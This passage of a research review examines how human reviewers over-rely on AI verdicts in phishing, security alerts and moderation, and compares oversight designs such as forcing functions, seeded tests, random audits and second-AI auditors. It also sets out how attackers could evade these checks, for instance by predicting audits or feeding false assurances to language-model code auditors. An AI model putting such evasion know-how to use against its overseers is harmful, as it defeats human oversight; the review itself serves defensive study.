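These results may be mixed partly because explanations affect people in two opposing ways. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tested 200 people who classified prices with an AI's help. Explanations directly made people less likely to switch from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. But explanations also made people trust the AI more and hold it more responsible for the decision, and people who did either tended to make this kind of switch more often. This indirect effect is less certain because the researchers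 measured trust and responsibility but did not assign them at random.

Professionals who see more of an AI's reasoning don't necessarily catch more of its errors. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) had 92 radiologists rate 15 sets of mammograms with AI suggestions that were wrong for 8 of the 30 breasts. Some could also open a heatmap of the suspicious areas, and some could see figures for features such as density and shape. Radiologists followed both right and wrong suggestions, with or without this information. Some had watched videos about the limitations of medical AI beforehand, but this made little difference.

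### Explained phishing warnings

Explanations look most promising in phishing warnings. *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?* (Cau, Desolda and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Greco and colleagues (2025) that compared warnings with and without explanations. When a warning appeared after people had opened an email, explaining what was suspicious made them less likely to click through to the link.

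Cau and colleagues then compared explanations written by experts with those written by two language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. The 750 participants thought they were trying out an email program. They followed between 7% and 15% of the real phishing links, depending on the explanation they saw, but most of the differences could easily be due to chance. The experts' explanations and Claude's gave similar protection.

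However, people also followed only 10% to 14% of the harmless links the tool had wrongly flagged. They obeyed the wrong warnings nearly as often as the right ones, so the explanations did little to help them tell the two apart. All the warnings in this comparison had explanations, so we can't tell from it how people would have treated unexplained false alarms.

The benefit in the earlier experiment may therefore have come from greater caution. Making people more obedient to warnings is useful if most warnings are right and a false alarm does little harm. The explanations of GPT-4's recommendations may also have made the people screening proposals more obedient, with worse results because more of the advice was wrong. Obedience also doesn't protect people from a phishing email that the filter has let through, because no warning appears.

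### When checking is easier than redoing the work

The results may also differ because some explanations are much easier to check than others, as Stanford researcher Helena Vasconcelos argues in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*. She describes an experiment in which people could check an AI's summary of a passage either by reading the passage or by working through the AI's explanation. Both were equally hard, so people unsurprisingly simply accepted the summary. She says people are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task.

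A phishing warning that points out a mismatch between a link's text and its real address meets this condition, because the user can compare the two in seconds. An argument for rejecting a health proposal does not, because judging the argument takes about as much work as judging the proposal. In the experiment on students and incomes, participants could not check the prediction at all, and the explanation mostly reworked facts they could already see. A heatmap is quick to look at, but it shows only where the AI found something, so the radiologist still has to decide how suspicious it is.

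The argument can be put as a rule. A check is worth making if:

Time it takes < chance that the verdict is wrong × chance that the check reveals the error × time the error would cost

Suppose that, for the made-up email filter from the first section, a missed attack causes 500 minutes of work and a check reveals 80% of errors. Before the attackers adapted, about one "benign" verdict in 1,900 was wrong, so a check was worthwhile only if it took less than about 12 seconds. Afterwards, about one in 163 was wrong, and a check of up to about two and a half minutes would have been worthwhile. The reviewer does not know that the error rate has risen, but a ten-second check is worthwhile at either rate.

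An AI's explanation for closing a security alert is hard to check if it doesn't link to the evidence. Rastogi and colleagues give a sample line from a server log that records a failed password for an "invalid user" called "admin" from the address 192.168.3.45. Addresses beginning with 192.168 belong to private networks. Suppose the AI closes the alert and explains that someone inside the organisation probably mistyped a username. This fits the log line, but an analyst who reads only the explanation can judge little more than whether it sounds plausible. To test it, she would have to find the right log and search it, which might take three minutes and is most of the original task.

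Now suppose the explanation links to that line in the log. Within ten seconds, she sees 300 more failed logins under different names in the surrounding lines. A person who mistypes a username does not produce that pattern, so she reopens the alert. By the rule above, and with the same costs, the ten-second check is worthwhile even when errors are very rare, while the three-minute search is not worthwhile even after the attackers have adapted.

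The link must open the surrounding records as well. If it opened only the line the AI quoted, the analyst would see that the quote was correct and might trust the verdict more. She should also consider who produced each piece of evidence. The server recorded the time and the address, but the attacker typed the usernames. He may be working from an employee's computer that he has taken over, so a genuine record can still mislead her if she assumes that an internal address is safe.

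In Rajhans's results, accuracy was higher with counterfactuals than with written reasons alone, which fits this account because counterfactuals gave analysts something definite to check. But counterfactuals also took longer, and neither Rajhans nor Cau and colleagues deliberately varied how easy a verdict was to check. To test this directly, researchers could give analysts the same wrong verdicts with either a stated reason or a link to the logs, and count how many they caught.

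### Showing the evidence without a verdict

A tool could also show the evidence without a verdict, as Si and colleagues did with Wikipedia passages in their experiment. People made fewer errors with the passages than with ChatGPT's explanations when ChatGPT was wrong, but they made more errors when it was right and took longer overall. Showing only the evidence would be a poor choice for a whole queue, but it might suit the items on which an attack would do the most harm.

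Research on phishing warnings supports the related approach of directing people's attention to the evidence. *Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is* (Petelka, Zou and Schaub, 2019) tested warnings placed close to the suspicious link, because email programs often make it hard to check where a link leads. In *Restricting the Link* (2025), an experiment with 1,320 people, warnings that focused attention reduced clicks more than warnings that imposed a delay, and combining the two reduced clicks further. Extra time seems to help less than a prompt to look in the right place. But fewer clicks may again partly reflect general caution, and both kinds of warning depend on the filter detecting something suspicious.

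### Labels and the willingness to say "I don't know"

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, found that labelling a verdict as AI-generated can make reviewers less careful. They gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score, which they attributed to either a person or an AI. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the objective rating if they believed the score came from an AI. When it was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

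The experts credited the harsh AI with more ability and responsibility, which accounted for over half of the effect. If moderators react the same way, they may be slower to restore a harmless post flagged by an AI than one flagged by a colleague, although marking student work is quite a different task. In the medical experiment Sánchez reviews, by contrast, the label made little difference.

An AI's answer can also make people less aware of what they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the advice almost stopped saying "I don't know", whether they had asked for it or it appeared on the screen unrequested.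 They answered correctly about a third as often as people without AI, but were nearly twice as confident.

This is a problem for tools that rely on reviewers to mark an item as uncertain or pass it to a senior colleague, because a reviewer who has already seen a wrong verdict may not feel uncertain. Rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones led people to seek and follow the AI's advice less, answer more accurately and admit ignorance more often, though still far less often than people who had no AI.

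## Which changes to the order of work, training and testing keep reviewers checking?

An organisation can have a reviewer judge each item before the AI's verdict appears, slow her down, warn her, let her practise on the AI's failures, hold her accountable for mistakes or plant test items in her queue. Most of these changes have reduced over-reliance in at least one experiment. But the errors in those experiments were simulated or planted, and no attacker adapted to the design.

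### Judging before seeing the verdict

A cognitive forcing function, as psychologists call it, is a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes a person think. Doctors have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested such steps with AI advice on 199 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small online tasks. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

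Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they made their own choice first and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
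| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did far worse than people who had no AI. The designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not show that judging first works better than a delay or a button.

Forcing also left overall accuracy almost unchanged. A rough estimate from the averages is that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate suggestions and 67% with forcing. If this is correct, forcing improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong on more than about one item in five. A security team might still accept the trade-off, given the harm a missed attack can do.

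Participants found the forcing designs more complex. In general, the more people liked and trusted an interface, the worse they did when its suggestions were wrong. A team that lets reviewers choose their interface may therefore lose the protection that forcing designs give. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that too much disruption can increase mental load and worsen performance.

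Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. In *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025), AI advice helped a large group of people online detect deepfakes (realistic fake media made with AI), but it made no difference whether they saw the advice while deciding or after an initial judgement.

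The deepfake result conflicts with the meal experiment less than it seems to. Forcing made no difference to overall performance in the meal experiment either. It helped only where the AI was wrong, and a comparison of overall performance could easily miss that benefit. Judging first also helps only if the first judgement has a reasonable chance of being right. People without AI identified the right ingredient in about half of the meals that the AI got wrong, but someone who cannot tell a deepfake from a real recording has little reason to stand by a first guess.

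Reviewers who first judge correctly on their own may still change their minds when they see a confident wrong verdict. In the logic-puzzle experiment, such verdicts made people give up about a third of their right answers. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts without AI caught 83% of the emails used for the planted false negatives. If analysts caught 83% alone and then abandoned a third of their correct answers after seeing the verdict, they would catch about 55%, barely more than the 54% caught by analysts who saw the verdict from the start.

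A tool could prevent this by locking the first judgement and sending disagreements to a colleague. The colleague would receive many emails, since analysts without AI called 35% of ordinary harmless emails malicious. Nobody has reported how well this arrangement works. Bono's results on the planted errors leave out the hidden-AI group, which never saw the verdicts.

Recording reviewers' first judgements also lets the organisation see what they would have decided alone and how often they change their minds. But judging first does not protect against an input that deceives both the reviewer and the AI.

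### Help that adapts to the reviewer's trust

An interface could interrupt reviewers only when they are most likely to defer to the AI. *Adjust for Trust* tested this with members of the public, who answered science questions, and with doctors, who diagnosed invented patients. Each person worked through 30 problems. For each one, they made an initial judgment alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, made a final decision, learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

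Doctors' ratings of their trust in the AI helped predict how they treated its next piece of advice. When they initially disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The AI then adapted its explanations to the trust rating. When trust was above 8, it gave one or two reasons why its own answer might be wrong, which reduced over-reliance by 10–23%. When trust was below 5, it gave a few sentences in support of its answer, which reduced under-reliance by 13–31%. Accuracy rose in both cases. Showing explanations at every disagreement generally worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

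Making people pause when their trust in the AI was high also helped. After seeing its answer to a science question, they were asked to consider it carefully and had to wait ten seconds before deciding. A ten-second message before the answer, saying that the AI was "thinking", was meant to reduce under-reliance but had little effect.

Each group had only 20 doctors, and the method needs information that most workplaces lack. People rated their trust after every problem and immediately learned the right answer. Estimates of trust based on people's behaviour matched these ratings only moderately and were especially poor at the extremes, where the method intervenes.

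The study had no attacker, and an attacker could probably exploit the supporting explanations. He might first cause the AI to make obvious errors so that the reviewer trusts it less. When he then sends an email that the AI wrongly considers harmless, the tool shows her reasons to believe the AI's verdict, because it is designed to restore her trust. Counter-explanations seem safer, because a reviewer who never discovers the attacks she has missed will probably keep trusting the AI, so the tool will keep giving her reasons to doubt it.

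### Warnings and instructions to stay sceptical

Telling reviewers to be sceptical takes almost no effort, but recent experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it works. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 131 people classify 216 images with advice they believed came from an AI. Some sorted geometric shapes, while others tried to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. The advice was right about 90% of the time at the beginning and end of the session. In the middle, its accuracy fell in steps to 75%, 60% and 45%.

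All participants were told that the AI was good at the task but might make some errors. One group was also told that these errors could be obvious, that human intuition was useful for spotting them, and that they should stay cautious. This group accepted about as much of the AI's advice as the other group (77% and 78%). Across both groups, people accepted 45% of the wrong advice.

Peters and Scharlau measured performance by *d′*, which shows how well people tell two categories apart and is zero when they are guessing.

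| Change in *d′* compared with working alone | Neutral instruction | Sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| When the advice was right | +1.5 | +1.4 |
| When the advice was wrong | −0.68 | −0.64 |

Only the difference for correct advice was statistically significant. The sceptical instruction therefore made correct advice slightly less useful without clearly protecting people from incorrect advice.

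Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, got a better result. In their first experiment, 175 students diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI was right on 50 of 60 samples and wrong on the other ten, all with 40% dark cells. Its errors were concentrated on one kind of sample, as they would be if an attacker had found a weakness.

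One group of students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. As the session went on, the uninformed group made more mistakes by following the AI on the 40% samples, where it was always wrong. In the second half of the AI-assisted samples, they made significantly more of these mistakes than the group that had read about the 20% error rate. Yet the uninformed group later gave the best estimate of the AI's error rate, 22% compared with a true rate of 17%.

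Different comparison groups may explain why the two studies' results differ. Both groups in the image experiment knew that the AI could make errors, so Peters and Scharlau tested only whether further encouragement to be sceptical helped. Vicente and Matute compared people who had been warned about errors with people who had not, and found that the warning helped. Their two wordings did not differ significantly. A first warning may therefore help while further urging adds little, and professional reviewers have usually had that first warning already.

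The tissue samples were also easy to check, since anyone who looked carefully could see which colour was more common. Even so, in Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who were warned and had the AI's help made more errors than people who worked without the AI. Parasuraman and Manzey still seem right that instructions do not prevent automation bias, though a warning may reduce it.

### Practising on the AI's failures

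People can learn more from experiencing a failure than from hearing that failures happen. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should check the system themselves. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter then told them how well they had detected the faults.

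In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly nine times and then missed a fault. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% overlooked it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the two groups did about equally well (22% and 18% overlooked it). The first group had apparently learned as much from one real miss as the second had from its training. A security analyst may not learn this way, because she may never find out about an attack she missed.

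The training did not help students avoid another kind of error, which was acting on a wrong diagnosis. When the aid finally named the wrong fault, 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. A fifth of those students had looked at all the information they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. An earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe found the reverse. Students who had experienced wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the system more closely when no alarm sounded.

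Training should include every kind of failure reviewers need to catch. An email analyst who practises only on false alarms may become better at questioning "malicious" verdicts without ever opening an email marked "benign". The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from a 2008 experiment that analysed only 23 students and tested them on the day of their training. Training must also teach reviewers what to look for. Radiologists who studied pairs of original and altered mammograms were no better afterwards at telling real images from altered ones.

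### Making reviewers accountable

Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, studied holding people responsible for their decisions as a way to make them check. Results since then have depended on whether people feel accountable. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights on which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but a later analysis of the same flights found that pilots who felt accountable did better. Careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable, so this does not show that an organisation can create the feeling.

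*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a more encouraging result from 52 students who identified targets in a simulated battle. Students whose aid was 60% reliable made more errors than those whose aid was 80% reliable, but this difference disappeared among students whom the researchers held accountable.

Accountability can also make people follow the AI, as fear of legal consequences did for two readers in the aneurysm experiment. If an analyst must justify every "benign" verdict she overturns but never the ones she accepts, agreeing is safer. An attacker whose emails get "benign" verdicts would benefit from that rule. Asking her what she checked, whether or not she agreed with the AI, would be better, though none of these studies tested such a rule.

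### Planting test items in the queue

Seeded test items give reviewers errors to find when real ones are rare, and show the organisation how often reviewers catch them. Airport security does this with threat image projection, software that inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of an ordinary bag. The software notifies the screener that the image was a test when she reports it, or that she missed it when she lets the bag through.

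Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020), in *SAIBERSOC*, built a similar tool for security operations centres. It works in four steps:

1. It stores recordings of network traffic from different stages of an attack, such as scanning for open connections or exploiting a known flaw.
2. It combines these recordings into a complete attack and changes the internet addresses to fit the organisation's network.
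3. It injects the attack at a chosen time into live traffic or a copy of the network, where the usual software raises alerts.
4. It compares the analysts' reports with the known details of the attack.

The researchers tested the tool on 124 master's students, who worked mostly in pairs with a real university monitoring system. Each team had 50 minutes to find two injected attacks. Some teams used the standard settings. For the others, the researchers had switched off detection rules that produced alerts irrelevant to the university, about 14% of all the rules. Among teams with the standard settings, 57% found at least one attack, compared with 71% of teams with fewer irrelevant alerts. The odds of reporting the less conspicuous attack were about three times as high with fewer irrelevant alerts.

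This experiment is the closest in this section to a test with deliberate attacks, though both attacks followed a fixed script. It shows that seeded attacks can reveal a difference in performance, but it does not show that they make people more vigilant. The students knew that at least one attack was coming, and the researchers did not penalise false reports. Only 48 of the 162 reports concerned the injected attacks. Rewarding staff only for catching test items would encourage them to flag everything, so a workplace that uses such rewards should count false alarms as well.

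SAIBERSOC plants an attack and leaves the detection software to respond. A tester can instead leave the item alone and falsify the AI's advice. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) call this a reliance drill in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*. They instructed the language model GPT-4o mini to give a convincing false answer, and it named a narrowed valve as the cause of a heart sound typical of a hole between the heart's upper chambers. A person who reports the error passes the drill, and one who accepts it may need a warning or more training.

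Falsified advice tests whether a reviewer overrules a wrong verdict, but the item still has its usual warning signs, as in Bono's trial. To measure protection against evasion, the organisation needs malicious items that actually fool the AI.

Hunter and colleagues have not tested reliance drills in an experiment, and they warn that a false diagnosis could harm a patient if nobody stops the drill in time. They also warn that staff may become anxious about being tricked, reject good advice or turn to AI tools that their employer does not monitor. They recommend explaining each drill afterwards, letting some doctors suspend drills when the risk is too high and, where a mistake would be catastrophic, running drills only in a separate training environment. In content moderation, drills could also corrupt the AI's training data, because moderators' labels may be used to train it. The platform should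 remove the test items before training.

### What a test score can show

Suppose a reviewer catches 40 of 50 seeded attacks. Her observed catch rate is 80%, but 50 items leave considerable uncertainty about her true rate. With *p* for the observed rate, *n* for the number of items and *z* = 1.96, a standard formula for a 95% interval is:

Range = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

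This gives a range of roughly 67% to 89%. If she reviewed all 60 of the attacks that the filter missed in the made-up email example, about 7 to 20 would get past her. Narrowing the range to about five points either side would take around 250 test items, which is too many for most individual reviewers. A team of ten could manage it with 25 each, but the result would describe the team as a whole and could hide one member who misses nearly everything.

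The range accounts only for chance in which test items were picked, and it applies to real attacks only if the test items are equally hard to catch. A reviewer might catch 80% of last year's phishing emails but only 40% of this month's, and testing on more of last year's emails would make the organisation more confident in the wrong figure. The organisation therefore needs to regularly add attacks that recently got through, along with new ones written by people hired to do so.

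Test items must also fit their surroundings. Rosso and colleagues require injected attacks to match the organisation's addresses, software and network, and analysts must not know about them in advance. If every test email came from the same few senders, reviewers could learn to recognise the tests and still miss real attacks.

Seeding also changes what reviewers expect to see. After the attackers adapted in the email example, about 3 of every 500 emails with a "benign" verdict were malicious. If the company adds 20 seeded attacks to 500 such emails, about 23 of the 520 are malicious, and the rate reviewers see rises from 0.6% to 4.4%. Reviewing the 20 extra emails would take about 36 minutes at the pace of Bono's analysts.

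The higher rate may counteract the prevalence effect and make the reviewer more alert. But it may also lead her to flag more harmless emails, just as the radiologists flagged more cancer-free mammograms when half of their mammograms showed cancer. Her score also describes her work only while the tests continue. If the company stops them, the base rate falls back to 0.6%. She may then start missing attacks again, and the company would have no test items to detect the misses.

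| Design | Error it reduces | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first, waiting for the verdict or asking for it | Over-reliance | Time and effort; possibly less benefit from right verdicts | Moderate but mixed; no attacks |
| Counter-explanations when trust is high | Over-reliance | Reading time; the tool must measure trust | Limited: one study with a simulated AI; no attacks |
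| Supporting explanations when trust is low | Under-reliance | Could make a wrong verdict more convincing | Limited: the same study; no attacks |
| Pause after the verdict when trust is high | Over-reliance | Ten seconds per item | Weak: one task; no attacks |
| Warning about AI errors | Over-reliance, mainly where errors are easy to check | Almost none; repeated urging may reduce use of good advice | Mixed; some tests used AI-generated images, but no attacker |
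| Practice with the AI's failures | The kind of error that people practise on | Training time | Weak: very small experiments; no attacks |
| Accountability | Over-reliance, if people feel accountable | May encourage defensive agreement | Mixed; no attacks |
| Seeded test items | Missed attacks, by measuring them and possibly by keeping reviewers alert | Review time, anxiety and a risk of real harm | Moderate for measurement, from students and scripted attacks; little for reducing over-reliance |

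## Which verdicts should go to a person, and what does the law require?

Training, pauses and test items help only with the items a reviewer opens, and most organisations have more items than reviewers can open. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which security teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. Organisations therefore have to choose which verdicts a person checks. They usually choose the uncertain ones, which works much better against ordinary errors than against attacks. The law in Europe and the United States calls for some human oversight but does not specify how many errors that oversight must catch.

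### Sending uncertain verdicts to people

Organisations usually set a confidence threshold, say 90%. The system carries out every verdict at or above the threshold and sends the rest to a reviewer. If the scores are well calibrated, reviewers spend their time on the cases where the AI is most often wrong. The best division of work in the fact-checking experiment with GPT-4o worked this way.

The rule fails when an attack produces a confident wrong verdict, because the email never reaches the analyst, who might have recognised it at once. Raising the threshold to 99% would send her many more ordinary emails, but an attacker who can test drafts against the filter would keep rewording them.

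An AI's confidence can also be misplaced without any attacker, when the items it judges differ from those it was trained on. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, trained an AI to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia and then applied it to Reddit. Of the comments it called toxic with a score of at least 93%, only 58% were toxic. A platform that removed those comments automatically would be wrong 42% of the time.

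An organisation can also route items by what is at stake. Mohsin and colleagues describe five levels of AI autonomy, from manual work to full automation, and match the level to the complexity and risk of the task. Routing by stakes is harder to evade in one respect, because rewording an email doesn't make the payroll server less important. But an attacker can still start with a less important machine and work towards the server from there.

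### Rules for where the AI may decide

Lai and colleagues propose conditional delegation, in which moderators decide in advance where the AI may act. A moderator searches for a word, reads comments that contain it and the AI's verdicts on them, and adds the word as a rule if the verdicts look reliable. The system then reports a comment only if it contains one of the chosen words and the AI classifies it as toxic. People could review the remaining comments, but the researchers assumed in their experiment that moderators would have no time for them.

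The researchers recruited 240 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Half wrote rules for Wikipedia comments, the kind the AI had learned from, and half for Reddit comments. A quarter worked without the AI, as many Reddit moderators do, so their rules reported comments based on words alone. The others saw the AI's verdicts. Some also saw the words behind each verdict highlighted, and some saw the highlights plus a list of the 15 words that most often led to the AI's verdicts. Participants earned 10 cents for every 100 toxic comments their rules reported and lost 10 cents for every 100 harmless ones.

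The main measure was precision, the share of reported comments that were really toxic.

| Comparison | Wikipedia comments | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and AI together, against the AI alone | More precise | More precise |
| Rules and AI together, against rules alone | More precise | No clear advantage |

People with no training in moderation could therefore tell fairly well where the AI was reliable. On Wikipedia, even the word "you" made a productive rule, because the AI could distinguish a personal attack from an ordinary use of the word. On Reddit, the AI was too weak to add much. People who saw the list of its usual words wrote rules faster, but their rules as a set were less precise than those of people working without the AI. The list may have led them to choose a swear word that Reddit users often use harmlessly.

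Nobody in this experiment was trying to evade the rules, and precision does not measure how many toxic comments the rules miss. A user who respells a slur escapes a keyword rule before the AI's verdict matters. For security, rules about what the AI may clear would make more sense. For example, a company could let its filter clear an email only if staff have corresponded with the sender for a year and the email contains no link or payment request. An attacker would then have to take over a known account, which is harder than rewording a message. Lai and colleagues did not test rules of this kind.

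### Routing by expected disagreement

Conformal prediction is a method that uses an AI's past performance to list the verdicts that remain plausible for a new item. For a comment that may or may not be toxic, it works as follows:

1. Take comments with known labels that the AI did not train on, and note the probability it gave to the right label for each.
2. Find the cut-off that 90% of those probabilities reach. Suppose it is 30%.
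3. For a new comment, keep every label to which the AI gives a probability of at least 30%.
4. If one label remains, apply it. If both remain, send the comment to a moderator.

If the AI rates a comment 85% likely to be toxic, the comment keeps only the "toxic" label, but at 60% it keeps both "toxic" and "not toxic". As long as new comments resemble the old ones, the labels a comment keeps will include the right one about 90% of the time. This holds even if the AI is bad, though a worse AI leaves more comments with both labels.

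Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, add a forecast of how much people would disagree about the comment:

Disagreement = 1 − 2 × |share of people who call the comment toxic − 0.5|

Disagreement about a comment is 1 if five out of ten people call it toxic, and 0.2 if nine do. The AI predicts a range for this number, and the comment goes to a moderator if the top of the range exceeds a limit the moderators choose. A controversial comment can therefore go to a moderator even when the AI's confidence in its verdict is high.

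The researchers tested the method on 38,855 comments from the Civil Comments platform, each labelled by at least ten people. The lists included the right label about 90% of the time, as intended. The AI had misjudged between 35% and 42% of the comments that kept both labels, depending on the version of the method. A moderator reading those comments would find an AI error in one of every two or three, far more often than in comments chosen at random. No moderators took part, so the test does not show how many of those errors they would have corrected.

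The 90% guarantee gives little protection against an attacker because it is an average over all items. If 1% of items were attacks, the AI could be confidently wrong about every one and still meet the guarantee. Villate-Castillo and colleagues also tried a separate cut-off for each label, which gives toxic comments their own guarantee. But that cut-off is still based on past comments, so the guarantee may not hold when an attacker writes something new.

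Expected disagreement may not help either if a comment looks harmless. In the combined model, both forecasts come from the same internal representation of the comment, so a disguise that hides the toxicity could well hide the controversy too. Before the test, the researchers restored disguised swear words to their normal spelling, so the test didn't cover one of the most common ways to evade a filter.

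### Random audits of cleared items

Confidence scores, keyword rules and forecasts of disagreement all depend on what an attacker writes, so he can influence them. A random audit avoids this because the organisation picks a share of the automatically cleared items at random for a person to judge. Seeded test items measure how well reviewers perform, whereas audits can find real attacks and show how much the AI is currently missing.

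If the AI clears *n* of an attacker's items:

Chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − audit rate × share of audited attacks that the reviewer catches)^*n*

If the organisation audits 2% of cleared items and the reviewer catches half of the attacks she audits, each cleared attack has a 1% chance of being caught. An attacker who gets 50 such items cleared then has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of being caught at least once.

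| Attacker's items cleared | Chance of at least one catch, 2% audited | Chance of at least one catch, 10% audited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |
| 300 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Audits are thus good at exposing long campaigns but nearly useless against a single fraudulent payment request. Even in a campaign, catching one message does little good unless the team uses its sender, link or wording to search for the rest.

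The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises each item independently. If the 50 emails are near-copies, she may recognise all of them or none. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the probability of a catch falls to about 32%.

Hiding the AI's verdict from the auditor should help, judging by Bono's phishing trial. Analysts working without AI in that trial caught 83% of the attacks. If the auditor caught the same share of the attacks she audited, she would have about a 57% chance of catching the attacker with 50 cleared items.

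Auditing a sample of ignored alerts is manageable. A team that ignored 67% of 4,484 daily alerts would leave about 3,000 unread each day. Auditing 2% of those would mean reading 60, which would take five hours at 12 an hour.

### Why the choice must be unpredictable

An audit loses most of its value if the attacker can predict it. If a team always checks the first emails of the day, the attacker can send his in the afternoon. Ranking alerts by severity creates a similar gap, because an attacker who knows the ranking can choose an attack whose alerts rank too low for the team to reach.

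In game theory, this is a contest in which the defender decides how often to examine each type of alert, and the attacker responds with whichever type does the most damage. In a made-up example, a team receives 600 login alerts and 400 attachment alerts a day and has time to examine 400. An undetected attack causes 100 hours of work if it comes through a login and 200 if through an attachment. Examining an alert always reveals any attack behind it.

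| Policy | Login alerts examined | Attachment alerts examined | Attacker's best choice | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always examine the attachments | 0% | 100% | Login | 100 hours |
| Draw 400 alerts at random | 40% | 40% | Attachment | 120 hours |
| Weight the draw by damage | 25% | 62.5% | Either | 75 hours |

The last policy makes both routes equally attractive to the attacker. If *a* and *b* are the shares of login and attachment alerts examined, then 100 × (1 − *a*) must equal 200 × (1 − *b*), and 600*a* + 400*b* must equal 400. Purely random selection does worse here than the fixed rule because the team spends too much time on the less harmful alerts. The last policy works even if the attacker knows its percentages, as long as he cannot tell which alerts the team will draw.

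Real teams know the possible damage only roughly, and real attackers do not always choose the best route. The example also leaves out flooding.

### Can a second AI replace the human check?

A second AI can read every cleared item, which people cannot. In the made-up email example, the filter cleared 9,762 emails after the attackers adapted, including 60 attacks. A 2% audit would cover 195 of those emails, including about one attack on average. Suppose a second AI recognised only 30% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless emails. It would pass 212 emails to the analysts, 18 of them attacks, so the analysts would read about as many emails as in the audit but find far more attacks.

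However, an attacker who can test his emails against both AIs may get all 60 past them, and then only the audit could reveal the problem. Shi and colleagues also found that two AIs tend to make the same mistakes.

The second AI may also trust the first system's output too much. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested this with language models that audit code for security flaws, using 916 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and its repaired version. A conventional analysis tool supplied notes on the code, such as whether the function checks a value before using it. The researchers varied only the notes. Some audits included a false note that a missing check was present, and others included a false note that an existing check was missing. The study covered 16,572 audits by 11 model configurations from four vendors.

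| Notes | Effect on the models |
|---|---|
| True | Almost no gain in accuracy (2 percentage points, possibly due to chance) |
| False assurance | Up to 19 points fewer real flaws found than with true notes |
| False alarm | No significant loss of accuracy, and often a gain |

When given a false alarm, the models looked for the check and often found it. They were much less likely to dispute a false assurance. Seven more models showed the same pattern in a replication. Similarly, in the phishing trial, a wrong "not malicious" verdict clearly misled analysts, while a wrong "malicious" verdict had no clear effect. A false assurance is more useful to an attacker than a false alarm because it gets a dangerous item cleared.

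Telling the models to treat assurances as claims to verify seemed to help at first, but the gain did not hold up on new code. It worked better to have the model first check each note against the code in a separate request. The audit then showed which notes had failed. For one model, this raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points on 300 new pairs, with no loss when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

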